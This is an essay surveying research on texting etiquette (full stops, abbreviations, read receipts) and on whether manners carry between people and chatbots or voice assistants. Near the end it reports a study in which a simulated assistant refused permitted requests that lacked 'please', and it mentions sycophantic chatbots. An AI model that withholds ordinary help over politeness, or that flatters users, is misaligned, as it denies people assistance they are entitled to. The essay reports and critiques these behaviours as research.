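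*The interactional principle in digital punctuation* (Busch, 2021) compares schoolwork and WhatsApp chats from 23 German teenagers. Their schoolwork had 72.1 full stops per 1,000 words and their chats had 3.7. Nearly half never used a full stop in their chats. Question marks were more frequent in the chats, at 17.2 per 1,000 words compared with 3.3 in schoolwork, so the teenagers had not simply stopped using punctuation. Kano, Sasaki and colleagues (2017) found a full stop after only about one sentence in twenty in university students' messages on LINE, Japan's main messaging app.

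### How an optional mark acquires meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect each contribution to a conversation to be relevant. Poirier, Cook and Klin apply this to texting in *Read. This. Slowly* (2025), arguing that when the grammar doesn't need a full stop, readers assume the writer added it for a reason and take it as a sign of tone. The tone is usually cold, possibly because a full stop suggests that the discussion is over, while three dots can invite the other person to go on (The Conversation, *Why does using a period in a text message make you sound insincere or angry?*).

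Rarity is essential to this. Suppose one in ten of a friend's messages is annoyed. If the friend ends every message with a full stop, the reader learns nothing from it, and the chance that a given message is annoyed stays at 10%. Now suppose the friend puts a full stop on 5% of ordinary messages and 25% of annoyed ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a message with a full stop is annoyed is

(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.36

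These rates are invented, but they show how a mark can become informative even when most annoyed messages lack it. Once readers take the full stop as cold, friendly writers have a reason to avoid it, which can make it a stronger sign of annoyance. If they cut its use in ordinary messages from 5% to 1%, the chance that a message with a full stop is annoyed rises to about 74%.

In Busch's study, a boy he calls Frank ended only 74 of his 841 messages with a full stop. When a friend invited him to play a video game, Frank replied "Ne sorry." ("Nope sorry."), and he turned down a meeting with "Nein. Leider nicht." ("No. I'm afraid not."). Busch thinks the full stops showed that Frank didn't want to discuss it further. Two refusals can't prove that, but Frank also gave no excuse and suggested no other time, which fits Busch's reading.

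These new meanings work only if the reader knows the writer's habits. Automaton's *Even in Japan, using a period when texting translates to "I'm pissed"* (2023) quotes a man who ended every message with a full stop, which led a much younger person to ask whether he was angry. He answered that he wasn't angry at all, just old. The younger person had judged his messages by how often their own generation uses full stops.

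### The full-stop experiments

In *Texting insincerely* (2016), Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on 126 students at Binghamton University in New York State. The students read short exchanges in which one person wrote something like an invitation and the other replied with one word, such as "Sure" or "Yup", with or without a full stop. Some exchanges looked like text messages and others like handwritten notes. The students rated the sincerity of each reply on a seven-point scale.

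Readers rated text-message replies with a full stop as less sincere, by about a fifth of a point, but the full stop made no reliable difference in handwritten notes. The notes contained the same words and the same mark, so readers must have been responding to what a full stop means in a text.

A fifth of a point is still a small effect. The students were also judging strangers' conversations, so they had no stake in them and didn't know how either person usually wrote. In 2018, Kenneth Houghton and two members of the original team published three more experiments, with 137 participants in total. PsyPost reports that readers again took one-word texts more negatively when they ended with a full stop. Celia Klin, the senior researcher, told Binghamton University that future studies should be closer to real texting and vary the relationship between the two people.

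Poirier and colleagues then tested messages with a full stop after every word, in the style of "No. Just. Go." Eighty students rated the emotion in these messages at 5.45 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the same words without full stops. The researchers call the effect very large (d = 1.16), but that figure reflects how consistent the difference was across 20 messages. The difference is less than half a standard deviation of the readers' ratings.

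In the next experiment, sending each word in its own bubble also strengthened the emotion slightly, from 5.65 to 5.89. Putting each word on its own line within one bubble made no reliable difference. An unusual layout alone wasn't enough, so readers seem to have responded to the break between messages, perhaps because they imagined a pause there.

All this work came from one university, which makes the Japanese replication valuable. In *Are Punctuated Sentences Off-putting to Young Adult?* (2023), Kaneta showed 69 students short LINE replies that expressed thanks or agreement. On a scale from 1 (very distant) to 7 (very close), replies without a full stop averaged 4.53 and those with one 3.67. The gap is much wider than in the American study, but each student saw every reply in both forms, which may have made the full stop unusually noticeable. Kaneta adds that a 2007 Japanese dictionary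 of punctuation listed seven uses of the full stop, including some from advertising and email, none of them clearly negative. So the cold meaning is probably quite recent.

By early 2024 the Japanese media were calling the problem "maruhara", which combines "maru", the name of the full stop, with "harassment". Asia Business Daily describes younger people who found a boss's "Understood" with a full stop cold or authoritarian. Hiyama, Okamura and Namba (2025) tested 62 students' reactions to messages between friends and messages about a part-time job. On a seven-point scale, the full stop made the writer seem about 0.4 points colder and about 0.4 points more polite. It had no significant effect on how intimidating or frightening the message seemed in either setting. But the job messages did not come from a boss, so the results don't rule out the complaint that made the word popular.

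The full stop isn't always cold, either. Albritton's *What's the Point?* (2022) reports a 2013 study in which 41 American students wrote texts to a friend in several imagined situations. They ended 11 of 34 messages with a full stop when the friend had failed to get a job, but only 3 of 37 when the friend had succeeded. A full stop looked suitably serious after "I'm sorry", where an exclamation mark would have looked wrong.

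The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the headlines made. Young readers tend to find a full stop slightly cold after a short, casual reply that would otherwise be friendly. The effect may well be different in longer, sad or formal messages.

People sometimes enforce such expectations openly. In another of Busch's chats, a girl called Lisa sent her friend a funny video and got back only "Cool". Lisa quoted the word with two question marks, then wrote a more suitable reaction in capitals with eleven exclamation marks. It turned out her friend couldn't hear the sound.

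### Abbreviations after the number pad

Early texters had good reasons to be brief. A standard text held 160 characters, many networks charged for each one, and most phones had only a number pad, so typing an "s" took four presses of the 7 key. "See you later" needed 28 presses, including the spaces, while "c u l8r" needed 17. On a smartphone, the full phrase takes 13 taps at most, and the abbreviation takes nine, including two to switch to the number keys and back. Word prediction can remove that small advantage.

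In a 2008 blog post, *Researchers: written English language will weather LOL storm*, the programmer Marco Arment wrote that he had spent half an hour on one correctly written text on an ordinary phone. He found that abbreviating a word on an iPhone, however, often took more effort than writing it out. He wondered whether the abbreviated style had been a temporary result of limited technology.

At the time, newspapers were warning that abbreviations would ruin young people's English. Sali Tagliamonte and Derek Denis (2008) checked this against more than a million words of instant messages by 72 Toronto teenagers. According to *Is Text Messaging Ruining English?*, on Dictionary.com, forms such as "lol", "omg" and "brb" made up only about 3% of the data. University of Toronto Magazine reports that "lol" alone made up about 0.2% of words. In ASCD's *Are Digital Media Changing Language?*, the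 linguist Naomi Baron reports 31 abbreviations and 90 acronyms in 11,718 words of American college students' instant messages, or about 1%. Of the acronyms, 76 were "LOL".

But these writers were mostly using computer keyboards and paid nothing per message, so their restraint is only weak evidence about texting on phones, though it is good evidence against the newspapers' claims. *Text Messaging and IM*, a 2007 paper by Rich Ling and Baron, notes that Crispin Thurlow and Alex Brown had also found abbreviations in text messages less common than the press suggested. Tagliamonte, in *So sick or so cool?* (2016), made a fairer comparison by collecting emails, instant messages and phone texts from the same young writers, 179,000 words in all. They used particular forms more or less often depending on the medium, but their grammar stayed much the same.

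Nenagh Kemp and Abbie Grace followed the change of keyboards more directly by comparing texts from seven successive first-year classes at an Australian university, from 2009 to 2015. The students' use of respelled and shortened words declined over the period. Different students took part each year, so the study can't show whether individuals gave up their old spellings or later students never learned them.

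Once the old limits ended, little kept most abbreviations in use. People who write "l8r" have no trouble reading "later", so the abbreviation lacks the lock-in that protects a telephone greeting. "Lol" has lasted better, probably because writers use it more to soften a remark than to save letters.

The 160-character limit on text messages also shaped Twitter, whose founders capped tweets at 140 characters so that a tweet and a username would fit in one message. The two-letter "RT" succeeded partly because tweets had to be so short.

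### Reply times and read receipts

People who send a text may wait a long time without knowing whether the other person has seen it, is busy or doesn't want to answer, so they have to decide how long a silence is acceptable. In Busch's study, Frank asked a friend to text him when a game was over. After twelve minutes he sent a question mark, and a minute later he apologised for being impatient. He evidently thought that after twelve minutes he could send a reminder but not a reproach.

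Researchers have better figures on reply times for email than for texts. In 2015, Farshad Kooti and his colleagues analysed about 16 billion messages among two million Yahoo users. Teenagers who replied took a median of 13 minutes, and people over 50 took 47. This doesn't prove that the young had a stricter rule about replying, because people also answered faster from phones than from computers, and the analysis left out unanswered messages.

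Read receipts show the sender that the other person has opened a message, so the sender can no longer explain a silence by assuming the message is unread. Caller identification similarly removed one innocent explanation for an unanswered call. A company can therefore tighten the etiquette of replying by turning read receipts on by default, without anyone agreeing to a new rule.

In November 2014, WhatsApp began turning its two grey ticks blue once the recipient had read a message. Many users complained, and within weeks the company let them turn the feature off, but those who did could no longer see other people's receipts. LINE has kept its "read" label compulsory, and Japanese speakers call reading a message without answering it "kidoku surū". Some users avoid triggering the label by reading the preview on the locked screen and opening the message only when they are ready to reply. Apple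 lets each iMessage user choose whether to send read receipts.

Comparing average reply times on LINE and iMessage wouldn't show whether people reply sooner when they cannot hide that they have read a message, because the two services' users also differ in age and country. WhatsApp's sudden change would have been a much better test if the company had published reply times from before and after.

### Phones on trains and at the table

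A phone call on a train also affects other passengers. Since the 1990s, Japanese railway operators have asked passengers to put their phones on "manner mode" (silent mode) and not to make calls. In 2003 operators around Tokyo agreed on a common policy, which also told people to switch their phones off near priority seats in case they interfered with pacemakers. Daisuke Okabe and Mizuko Ito observed train passengers at about that time and saw few voice calls and a lot of typing.

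Newer phones made interference much less likely, and in 2015 operators in eastern Japan relaxed the pacemaker rule to apply only on crowded trains, but they still asked passengers not to make calls. Passengers' complaints suggest that following this request has become routine. Mobile phones ranked first when Japan's private railways began ranking complaints around 2000, but in recent years noisy conversation, careless coughing and the way people sit have ranked higher.

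Announcements are well suited to establishing a rule like this because everyone in the carriage hears them at once. A passenger who takes a call therefore knows that all the others know the rule, which is close to the common knowledge that Lewis required for a convention. American telephone companies had discouraged chatting through notices in their directories, which customers read separately at home. Japanese passengers also gave up less than those customers were asked to, since they could still send messages.

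The operators may deserve less credit than this implies, because Japanese commuters may have wanted quiet carriages anyway. Nobody has compared similar lines with and without announcements. The announcements probably helped turn a widespread preference into a rule that strangers could rely on each other to follow.

American opinion looks more permissive. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 3,200 adults, published in 2015, 75% said it was generally fine to use a phone on public transport, 38% said so of restaurants, and 12% of family dinners. But Pew asked about using a phone, which includes reading and typing in silence, so a Tokyo commuter who would never take a call on a train could have agreed with the 75%. Some Americans have wanted quiet trains too. Amtrak introduced its Quiet Cars around 2000, after regular passengers on an early train to Washington asked for one.

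Americans were more divided about using phones in company, and often did what they disapproved of. In the same survey, 89% of phone owners said they had used their phone at their most recent social gathering, while 82% of adults thought that using phones at gatherings hurt the conversation at least occasionally. Not all of this use was rude, since many people had taken photographs or looked something up for the group.

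Some experimental evidence supports keeping phones off the table. Ryan Dwyer, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn (2018) had about 300 people share a meal in a café, with their phones either on the table or put away. Those with phones on the table felt more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less. In a 2023 Pew survey, 46% of teenagers said their parent was at least sometimes distracted by a phone when they tried to talk, but only 31% of parents said this of themselves.

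### What age differences show

Older and younger people may differ because each generation keeps what it learned when young, because people change their manners as they grow older, or because everyone is changing and the young are ahead. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

Hiyama and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Asako Miura and Fujio Toriumi about messages from a boss that ended with either a full stop or an exclamation mark. Younger people were more likely than middle-aged people to find the full stop cold and intimidating, but also more likely to find it polite. The simplest explanation is that older people learned to write when every sentence needed a full stop, and kept using it when they began texting. If so, the mark's meaning is changing as newer writers gradually replace older ones, much as "aroma" gave way to "S" on the beer-review site.

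But part of the gap could close as young people get older. A 2003 study of mobile email, also cited by Hiyama and colleagues, found that Japanese students used more full stops when writing to people senior to them. The students already knew both styles and may use the formal one more once they have office jobs. People may also outgrow "lol". Older teenagers in the Toronto study preferred "haha", and Tagliamonte's 16-year-old daughter said she had used "lol" "when I was a kid".

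Surveys that repeat the same question over many years give better evidence. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs (2025) has asked three times what people usually say to someone who has just made a delivery. In 2005, 49.8% said "gokurōsama", roughly "thanks for your trouble", which many Japanese speakers now consider condescending. By 2024, 19.7% did, and the share saying "arigatō", the ordinary "thank you", had risen from 36.6% to 70.0%.

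Roughly a quarter of Japan's adult population was new by then, because older people had died and younger ones had grown up. Even if everyone who died had said "gokurōsama" and none of the new adults did, the phrase's share would have fallen by only about 25 points. It fell by 30, so some adults must have changed what they said. The agency switched from interviews to postal questionnaires in 2020 and advises caution in comparing results with earlier years, but the shift was already well under way in 2015.

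Adults can therefore drop a familiar phrase once they think it impolite. Nobody has yet published the same kind of series for full stops. The students who rated "Yup." for Gunraj and colleagues are now mostly in their thirties, and many of them probably text people ten years younger. If they still find the full stop cold, and today's students find it colder, the rule is still changing. If they have stopped noticing it, much of the supposed generation gap was due to their age at the time.

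## Whether habits pass between people and machines

People often text friends and question chatbots on the same phone. They might use the manners they learned with friends on the chatbot, or get used to being blunt with the chatbot and become blunter with friends. Psychologists call this spillover. Nearly thirty years before ChatGPT, researchers began by studying whether manners carry over from people to machines. Parents have worried mostly about the other direction, that machines will make children rude.

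### Rating a computer that asks about itself

Reeves and Nass (1996) claimed that people are just as considerate to a computer that asks about its own performance as they are to a person who asks about their own work. They gave the example of a telephone call. If one of them rang to ask how you liked their book, you would probably be polite and say it was fine, but you might give a less positive answer if someone else asked.

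Clifford Nass and his colleagues first reported the experiment behind this claim in 1994, and Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney described it in full in 1999. They recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates who used computers every day. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out the procedure:

1. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, and the student rated how much they already knew about each. The experimenters said the program chose facts to suit the student, but everyone saw the same 20.
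2. The student took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The questions did not really have correct answers.
3. The computer told every student that the same eight answers were right. After each question it displayed praise for its own teaching, so that the polite response would be obvious.
4. The student rated the computer on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten students did this on the same computer, ten on an identical one in the next room and ten on paper.

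The program had no voice or face, and it called itself "this computer" instead of "I". Even so, students who rated it on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on the other computer gave it 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that these students were being polite instead of giving their own opinions.

Participants in such experiments usually insisted they would never treat a computer socially, so they can hardly have believed it was human. They don't seem to have been polite for the programmer's sake either, since Shyam Sundar and Nass found in 2000 that people behaved differently when they thought they were dealing with a person through the computer. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, prefer an explanation called mindlessness, in which certain cues set off a social response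 before the user considers whether it makes sense. The computer provides these cues by using words, reacting to what the user has done and filling roles that people used to fill, such as teaching. If so, people learn the habit of politeness with one another, and a computer can trigger it by accident.

Reeves and Nass did not expect the response to fade. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, and that thirty years of computers could not change this. Their theory, usually called "computers are social actors", is still in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a useful theoretical basis for research on politeness and AI.

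### The failed replication

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, mostly young women, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 whether people gave it on the same computer or the other one.

The original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is extremely large for a psychology experiment. With only ten people in a group, a difference has to be very large to reach statistical significance, so small studies that report an effect tend to exaggerate it. Heyselaar's larger sample is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, which rules out an effect near the original size but not slight politeness.

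Heyselaar concludes that people have stopped treating desktop computers as social actors. The averages don't fit this conclusion well. If people had stopped being polite, ratings given on the same computer should have fallen toward the more candid 4.5. Instead, ratings given on the other computer were higher than in the original study. Heyselaar suggests a possible reason: people now assume computers share data over the internet, so participants may have been polite in both rooms. They may also have liked the program more than the Stanford students did. The averages come from two countries, three decades apart, so comparing them can't settle the matter.

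### Whether the response fades with familiarity

Heyselaar's main explanation is that computers were more novel in the early 1990s. Even daily users mostly wrote documents and email, and weren't used to a program that taught them and marked their answers. On this view, people respond socially to a new technology for a while and then stop. Heyselaar cites experiments in which people responded socially to newer devices, including a talking car navigation system (2005) and a lost robot that asked for help (2016).

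The other studies on Heyselaar's list support this explanation less well. Heyselaar classes robots as novel in 2016 but familiar in 2021, although most people still had little contact with them. Heyselaar also cites a 2003 study as a test of a text-based chatbot that was no longer novel. But *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) describes that study as a web survey that included the researcher's photograph, and web surveys were still fairly new in 2003.

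Comparing experienced and inexperienced users is a better test of the familiarity explanation, and the results have counted against it. In 2004, Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles found that flattery from a computer pleased experienced users and improved their opinion of it, but did not have these effects on novices. They suggested that practice makes using a computer more automatic, so experienced users pay less attention and respond mindlessly more often.

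Three years later, Johnson and Gardner studied 60 students, some of whom worked in teams with a computer. The experienced students on these teams rated the computer's information lower than did experienced students who worked alone or only with people. Johnson and Gardner count this as a social response too, because people can be especially harsh on a disappointing member of their own group. But a theory that can explain both liking and disliking the computer is hard to test.

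In a six-week study by Pfeifer and Bickmore, 25 adults, all but two of them women, could talk each day to an animated exercise counsellor on their home computers. Afterwards, they were asked, either by the counsellor or in a line of text, how long they had walked the day before. People like to report good behaviour, so the researchers expected participants to log in more often after walking more. They also expected this tendency to weaken with time.

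The tendency weakened for people who answered the text question but grew stronger for those who answered the counsellor. In the study's statistical model, the slope relating steps to logging in fell from 0.77 to 0.28 over 40 days with text and rose from 0.18 to 1.38 with the counsellor. A slope of zero would mean that walking made no difference to logging in. This is only indirect evidence about manners, since someone who is ill may neither walk nor log in. Both groups had also spoken to the same counsellor before answering. Even so, the opposite trends suggest that whether a social response lasts depends on more than familiarity, and may also depend on how human the machine seems.

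### When people think the partner is human

Social behaviour does not depend on cues alone, because it also changes with what people are told about their partner. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had everyone hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some participants that they were writing to a person in the next room. Those participants did much more to establish a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people made more effort to please or appease an interviewer they believed to be human.

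Labelling a reply as AI-written still affects how people respond to it, even though AI has become much better at conversation. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI-written replies created more closeness than human-written ones, but only when participants thought a human had written the AI's replies.

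People therefore carry social habits over to machines, but less strongly than Reeves and Nass claimed, and knowing that the partner is a machine can weaken these habits further. The experiments measured ratings, friendliness and self-presentation more than words such as "please". A user could describe a chatbot generously in a survey and still send it commands without a "please".

### What parents feared

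Voice assistants made many parents worry that children would carry habits from machines over to people. A child who orders an adult to play a song will often be asked "What's the magic word?", while an assistant normally plays the song without a "please". Anmol Arora, an academic physician at the University of Cambridge, made this point in Nautilus' *Don't Worry If Your Kids Aren't Polite to Alexa* (2022). If children get what they want without saying "please" many times a day, they may start leaving it out with people too. Amazon and Google responded with optional features that rewarded polite requests.

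The worry that children will carry rudeness from assistants to people assumes that they treat the two alike. Jordan Shapiro of Temple University told Nautilus that children can "code switch", as bilingual children do when they speak one language at home and another at school. He was more concerned about the data that assistants collect, and said he didn't want his children to think they had to say "please" to a surveillance system. Parents, teachers and friends also continue to correct a child who is rude to them, and an assistant's influence would have to outweigh their reactions to make the child rude.

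### The "bungo" experiment

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested whether children who learned a phrase from a machine would also use it with people. The 22 children were aged 5 to 10, and all had used a voice assistant before. Each child talked to an animated character on a tablet while a researcher secretly controlled the character from another room.

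The character told the child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. After some ordinary conversation, its speech slowed to about a fifth of the standard rate. Fourteen children said "bungo" the first time this happened. The other eight needed one to three reminders, but all of them learned to use the word on their own.

The child then talked to a second character with a different voice, which also slowed down but never mentioned the word. Next, the researcher left, and the child's parent slowed down while chatting with the child, as instructed, though three parents forgot or ran out of time. The researcher, whom the child had first met that day, then returned and asked three interview questions very slowly. Finally, parents tried slowing down at home and emailed the researchers about what happened.

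| Partner | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |
| Parent at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |

The children said "bungo" to the characters matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully. One girl smiled, told her mother "You're not a robot!" and then tried "Bungo?" Her mother went back to normal speech and they grinned at each other. Several parents said the word was an inside joke at home. The joke worked because the children knew the rule was for machines, so saying it to a parent meant pretending the parent was one.

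Not every child enjoyed this. Six questioned why their parent was acting like one of the characters, and two were clearly frustrated. One of them looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?"

With the researcher, most children waited for the slow question to end and then answered it. Some stared, smirked or glanced at their parent, so they had evidently noticed the slow speech. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children quickly learn a phrase from a machine but choose carefully where to use it. The children seem to have followed the rule that it is rude to interrupt an unfamiliar adult.

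The gap between parents and the researcher is probably real, despite the small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 85% for parents in the laboratory and 7% to 39% for the researcher. But the researcher slowed down for only three questions, while the second character could give a child five chances to say the word. The researcher also always came after the parent, when children may have tired of the joke.

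The experiment had no control group that learned the word from a person, so it is unknown whether children repeat a machine's phrases more or less readily than an adult's or another child's. The main part took less than an hour on average. The follow-up at home happened within a day and relied on parents' reports.

Learning "bungo" is also a poor test of whether children will stop saying "please". The children picked up a new word that had an obvious effect, but parents fear that children will gradually drop an old one. By seven, a child has practised "please" with adults for years and has probably been reminded to say it many times. Hiniker told the University of Washington that parents shouldn't worry, but added that assistants might still subtly influence children's language or tone. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that children will treat everyone like Alexa, but it couldn't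 detect a slow change in how often they say "please".

### Adults who had just used a chatbot

The 2024 essay *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* extends the worry to adults, predicting that chatbots will train people to speak with the cold precision of a programmer. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classed the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, so there is plenty of bluntness that could carry over.

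In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024), Tey, Mazar and colleagues ran two preregistered studies to test whether talking to a bot affects how people then judge others. All 1,261 participants dealt with GPT-4, but some thought it was a person called Alex (as described in Gu, Chen and colleagues, *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, 2026). Those who knew it was an AI wrote more demanding messages and then judged an unrelated person's work more harshly.

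The difference was 0.24 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had knowingly talked to an AI would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. We can't tell from this comparison whether talking to the AI made people harsher or talking to "Alex" made them kinder.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, directly examined how people wrote to another person after using ChatGPT. They asked American supervisors to improve ChatGPT's answers while expressing anger, blaming it, praising it or staying neutral. They then asked the supervisors to write an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a testing step. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they excluded the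 19 replies that contained the word.

Raters found more negative emotion in the emails of people who had blamed ChatGPT than in those of people who had praised it (averages of 2.21 and 1.38, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations). The first group's emails also contained more hostility and disappointment.

But Bernays and colleagues had told people which tone to use and given them an example, so they had just practised blaming someone for poor work when they received Jamie's confession. The reported difference is between the blame and praise groups, and it doesn't establish that either group wrote differently from people who had stayed neutral. Ordinary users may leave out "please", which is much milder than telling a chatbot to be ashamed.

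Other experiments have varied how the machine treats people. Ashley Harrell and Margaret Traeger (2025) studied more than 83,000 decisions by 4,171 people in games where players could cooperate or act selfishly. People who had played with selfish bots later cooperated less with other people. In another study, people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish an unrelated human wrongdoer. These participants seem to have reacted to bad treatment, so their behaviour provides little evidence about whether giving orders makes people ruder.

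An agreeable chatbot could also do harm. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a single conversation with a chatbot that flattered users and took their side made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Gu and colleagues suspect that such chatbots also reinforce bluntness, because users get an accommodating answer however they ask, and call the possible result "norm leakage". Cheng's experiment is better evidence that agreeable chatbots can do harm than that they reinforce bluntness, since the chatbot's opinion of the conflict could have changed people's minds without changing how they spoke.

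Even watching a machine may affect how people see one another. PsyPost describes experiments by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill in which seeing an emotional, dancing robot made participants view people as less human. The effect reversed when the robot had plainly superhuman abilities, such as X-ray vision. People may therefore be less prone to the effect when they see a machine as clearly different from themselves. The "bungo" children made that distinction when they insisted that their parents weren't robots.

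### How long the effects last

None of these studies followed users for years. Most measured behaviour within minutes or hours of using a machine, when a passing mood could have the same effect as a habit. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how long spillover lasts and how large it is in everyday life. They also call for research on children and cite no study that tracked children's manners over time.

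In a four-week study in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more reported socialising less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use and had no group that avoided chatbots, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. The finding also concerns how much people socialised, not how politely they treated others.

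Four weeks could be long enough for frequent users to form a habit, but habits depend on cues, so spillover should be strongest where writing to a person most resembles writing to a chatbot. It is more likely in a quick request to a colleague on office chat than at a family dinner, but none of these experiments compared the two.

A convincing test would need about 270 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Tey and colleagues found. Researchers would have to recruit many more if they expected people to drop out. A comparison group that avoids chatbots would be hard to maintain, because Bernays and colleagues put ChatGPT alone at more than 800 million weekly users. Researchers could instead ask half the participants to write courteously to chatbots for a year or two, then compare how the two halves write to their coworkers.

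## Early attempts to set manners between people and assistants

Companies acted without waiting for such a trial. In spring 2018, about three and a half years after the first Echo, Amazon and Google both announced features that would praise people for saying "please" to a voice assistant. Between 2017 and 2021, Amazon and Apple also changed how their assistants answered sexual insults, and Apple stopped giving new American users a female voice by default. California made it illegal to use certain kinds of bots without disclosing that they were bots.

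All these attempts changed a product or a law. Whether they changed how people behave is a separate question, and for several of them nobody has published a measurement. That is different from a test that looked for an effect and found none, so the table keeps the two apart. (A wake word is the word or phrase that gets an assistant's attention, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri".)

| Attempt | Did people behave differently? | Did the difference last? |
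|---|---|---|
| Praise for saying "please" (2018) | Never measured in public | Unknown |
| Refusing impolite requests (experiment, 2018) | Yes, they said "please" more | Not tested |
| "Excuse me" as a wake word (experiments, 2020 and 2023) | Not in the larger test | No difference to follow up |
| "Please" in the wake word (experiment, 2023) | Yes, with mixed results | Not tested |
| Firmer replies to insults (2017–2019) | Never measured in public by the companies | Unknown |
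| No default female voice (2021) | Never measured in public | Unknown |
| Bots that announce themselves (since 2018) | Yes, customers were curter and bought less in one large experiment | Unknown |

### Praise for saying "please"

The older approach was to make "please" compulsory. In 2017 the toy company Mattel announced Aristotle, a smart speaker that, according to GeekWire, would have let parents require children to say "please" before getting an answer. Mattel cancelled it before release. Williams, Grollman and colleagues (2020) write in *Excuse Me, Robot* that Amazon also began with a mode that rejected requests without "please", but switched to praise after hearing that the requirement would probably backfire.

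On 25 April, Amazon (2018) announced Magic Word, a feature that would give "positive reinforcement" to children who said "please" while asking Alexa questions. It was part of a free set of parental controls that reached existing Echo speakers from 9 May. Alexa may reply "Thanks for asking so nicely" to a child who says the word, but still answers if the child leaves it out. Some accounts from the time describe a setting that made the speaker ignore impolite commands, but Amazon's announcement mentions only praise.

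Google announced its own feature, Pretty Please, two weeks later. The Next Web (2018) reported that parents would be able to switch it on and that the Assistant would then stay silent until someone said "please". The version Google released on 29 November was milder. Saying "please" was optional, but people who said "please" or "thank you" would often get a friendlier reply, such as "Thanks for asking so nicely. Alright, 5 minutes. Starting now." (Rincon, 2018, *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays*). Google switched the feature on by default for everyone whose voice its speakers had learned to recognise, including adults.

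Praise of this kind is limited because it can only follow a "please". If a child makes 20 requests a day and says "please" in half of them, Alexa can praise the child ten times a day, but if the child says it in 2% of them, the praise comes about once every two and a half days. The children whose manners most worry their parents would hardly notice the feature unless a parent prompted them, and that parent could also praise them. In the "bungo" experiment, by contrast, a character told the children the new word and what it would do.

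Some people also doubted that the problem needed solving. The University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) reported that many psychologists thought politeness to assistants mattered less than parents supposed, and might even be a distraction. Williams and colleagues suspected that praise would teach children to say "please" without teaching them to be polite, and that people would eventually find the extra replies annoying.

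Neither company seems to have published any figures. In a review of the year, Google wrote that Pretty Please had "helped people encourage polite manners with their family", but did not say how it knew. Google was well placed to measure the effect, because it switched the feature on for all recognised voices at once. It could have compared how often these users said "please" before and after that day, with unrecognised voices as a comparison group. It would have needed to check again some months later, because many people probably said "please" in the first week just to hear what would happen.

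The features have lasted since 2018. Amazon was still advertising the "magic word" to British parents in April 2025. According to Amazon's guide *How parents can use Alexa devices with their kids*, "Polite mode" is on by default in the children's version of Alexa. The guide also includes the advice that there is "no right or wrong answer" to how parents should treat Alexa, so Amazon has built in a preference for "please" without presenting it as a rule.

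It is less clear what has happened to these features since both companies moved to assistants built on large language models. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) dates the general American release of Alexa's successor to 4 February, but whether Alexa+ keeps the children's praise in its old form is uncertain. Pretty Please is not on Google's long published list of features removed from the Assistant, but Google is replacing the Assistant itself. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household that switches to the new one cannot switch back.

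One complaint about that switch suggests that less deliberate features can matter too. The old Assistant could keep listening for a few seconds after answering. A user in *Loss of Continued Conversation on Home Devices After Gemini Switch*, a thread on Google's support forum, wrote that the family had used those seconds to keep small children in the habit of saying thank you. Without them, there was no longer a natural moment to say it. This is one family's experience, but the difficulty is general, because "thank you" comes after the answer, whereas "please" fits inside the request. Someone who has to repeat the wake word to thank a speaker will probably not bother.

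### Refusing impolite requests

In *If You Ask Nicely* (2018), Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues at the University of Bremen tested the harsher approach that Amazon had avoided. Twenty adults used a simulated speech assistant called Eliza, which rejected impolite requests and told them so. Eliza would not answer a bare question about the weather in Paris, but it would answer "Would you please tell me how the weather will be in Paris?"

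Most participants gave in and said "please" significantly more often. Afterwards, many denied that Eliza was entitled to politeness, and criticised its attitude or its refusal to help. Williams and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning. They add that the rebukes made people like the assistant less, and suggest that participants said "please" mainly to avoid being told off again.

The earlier model of "please" would predict this result. A refusal reduces v_A, the value of a bare request, to almost nothing. A user who wants an answer should then say "please" whatever anyone else does or thinks, and should stop once the refusals stop, unless it has become a habit. The experiment was too short to show whether it would. With only 20 people, it also gives a poor idea of how large the effect would be in a home, although the direction of the effect is hardly surprising.

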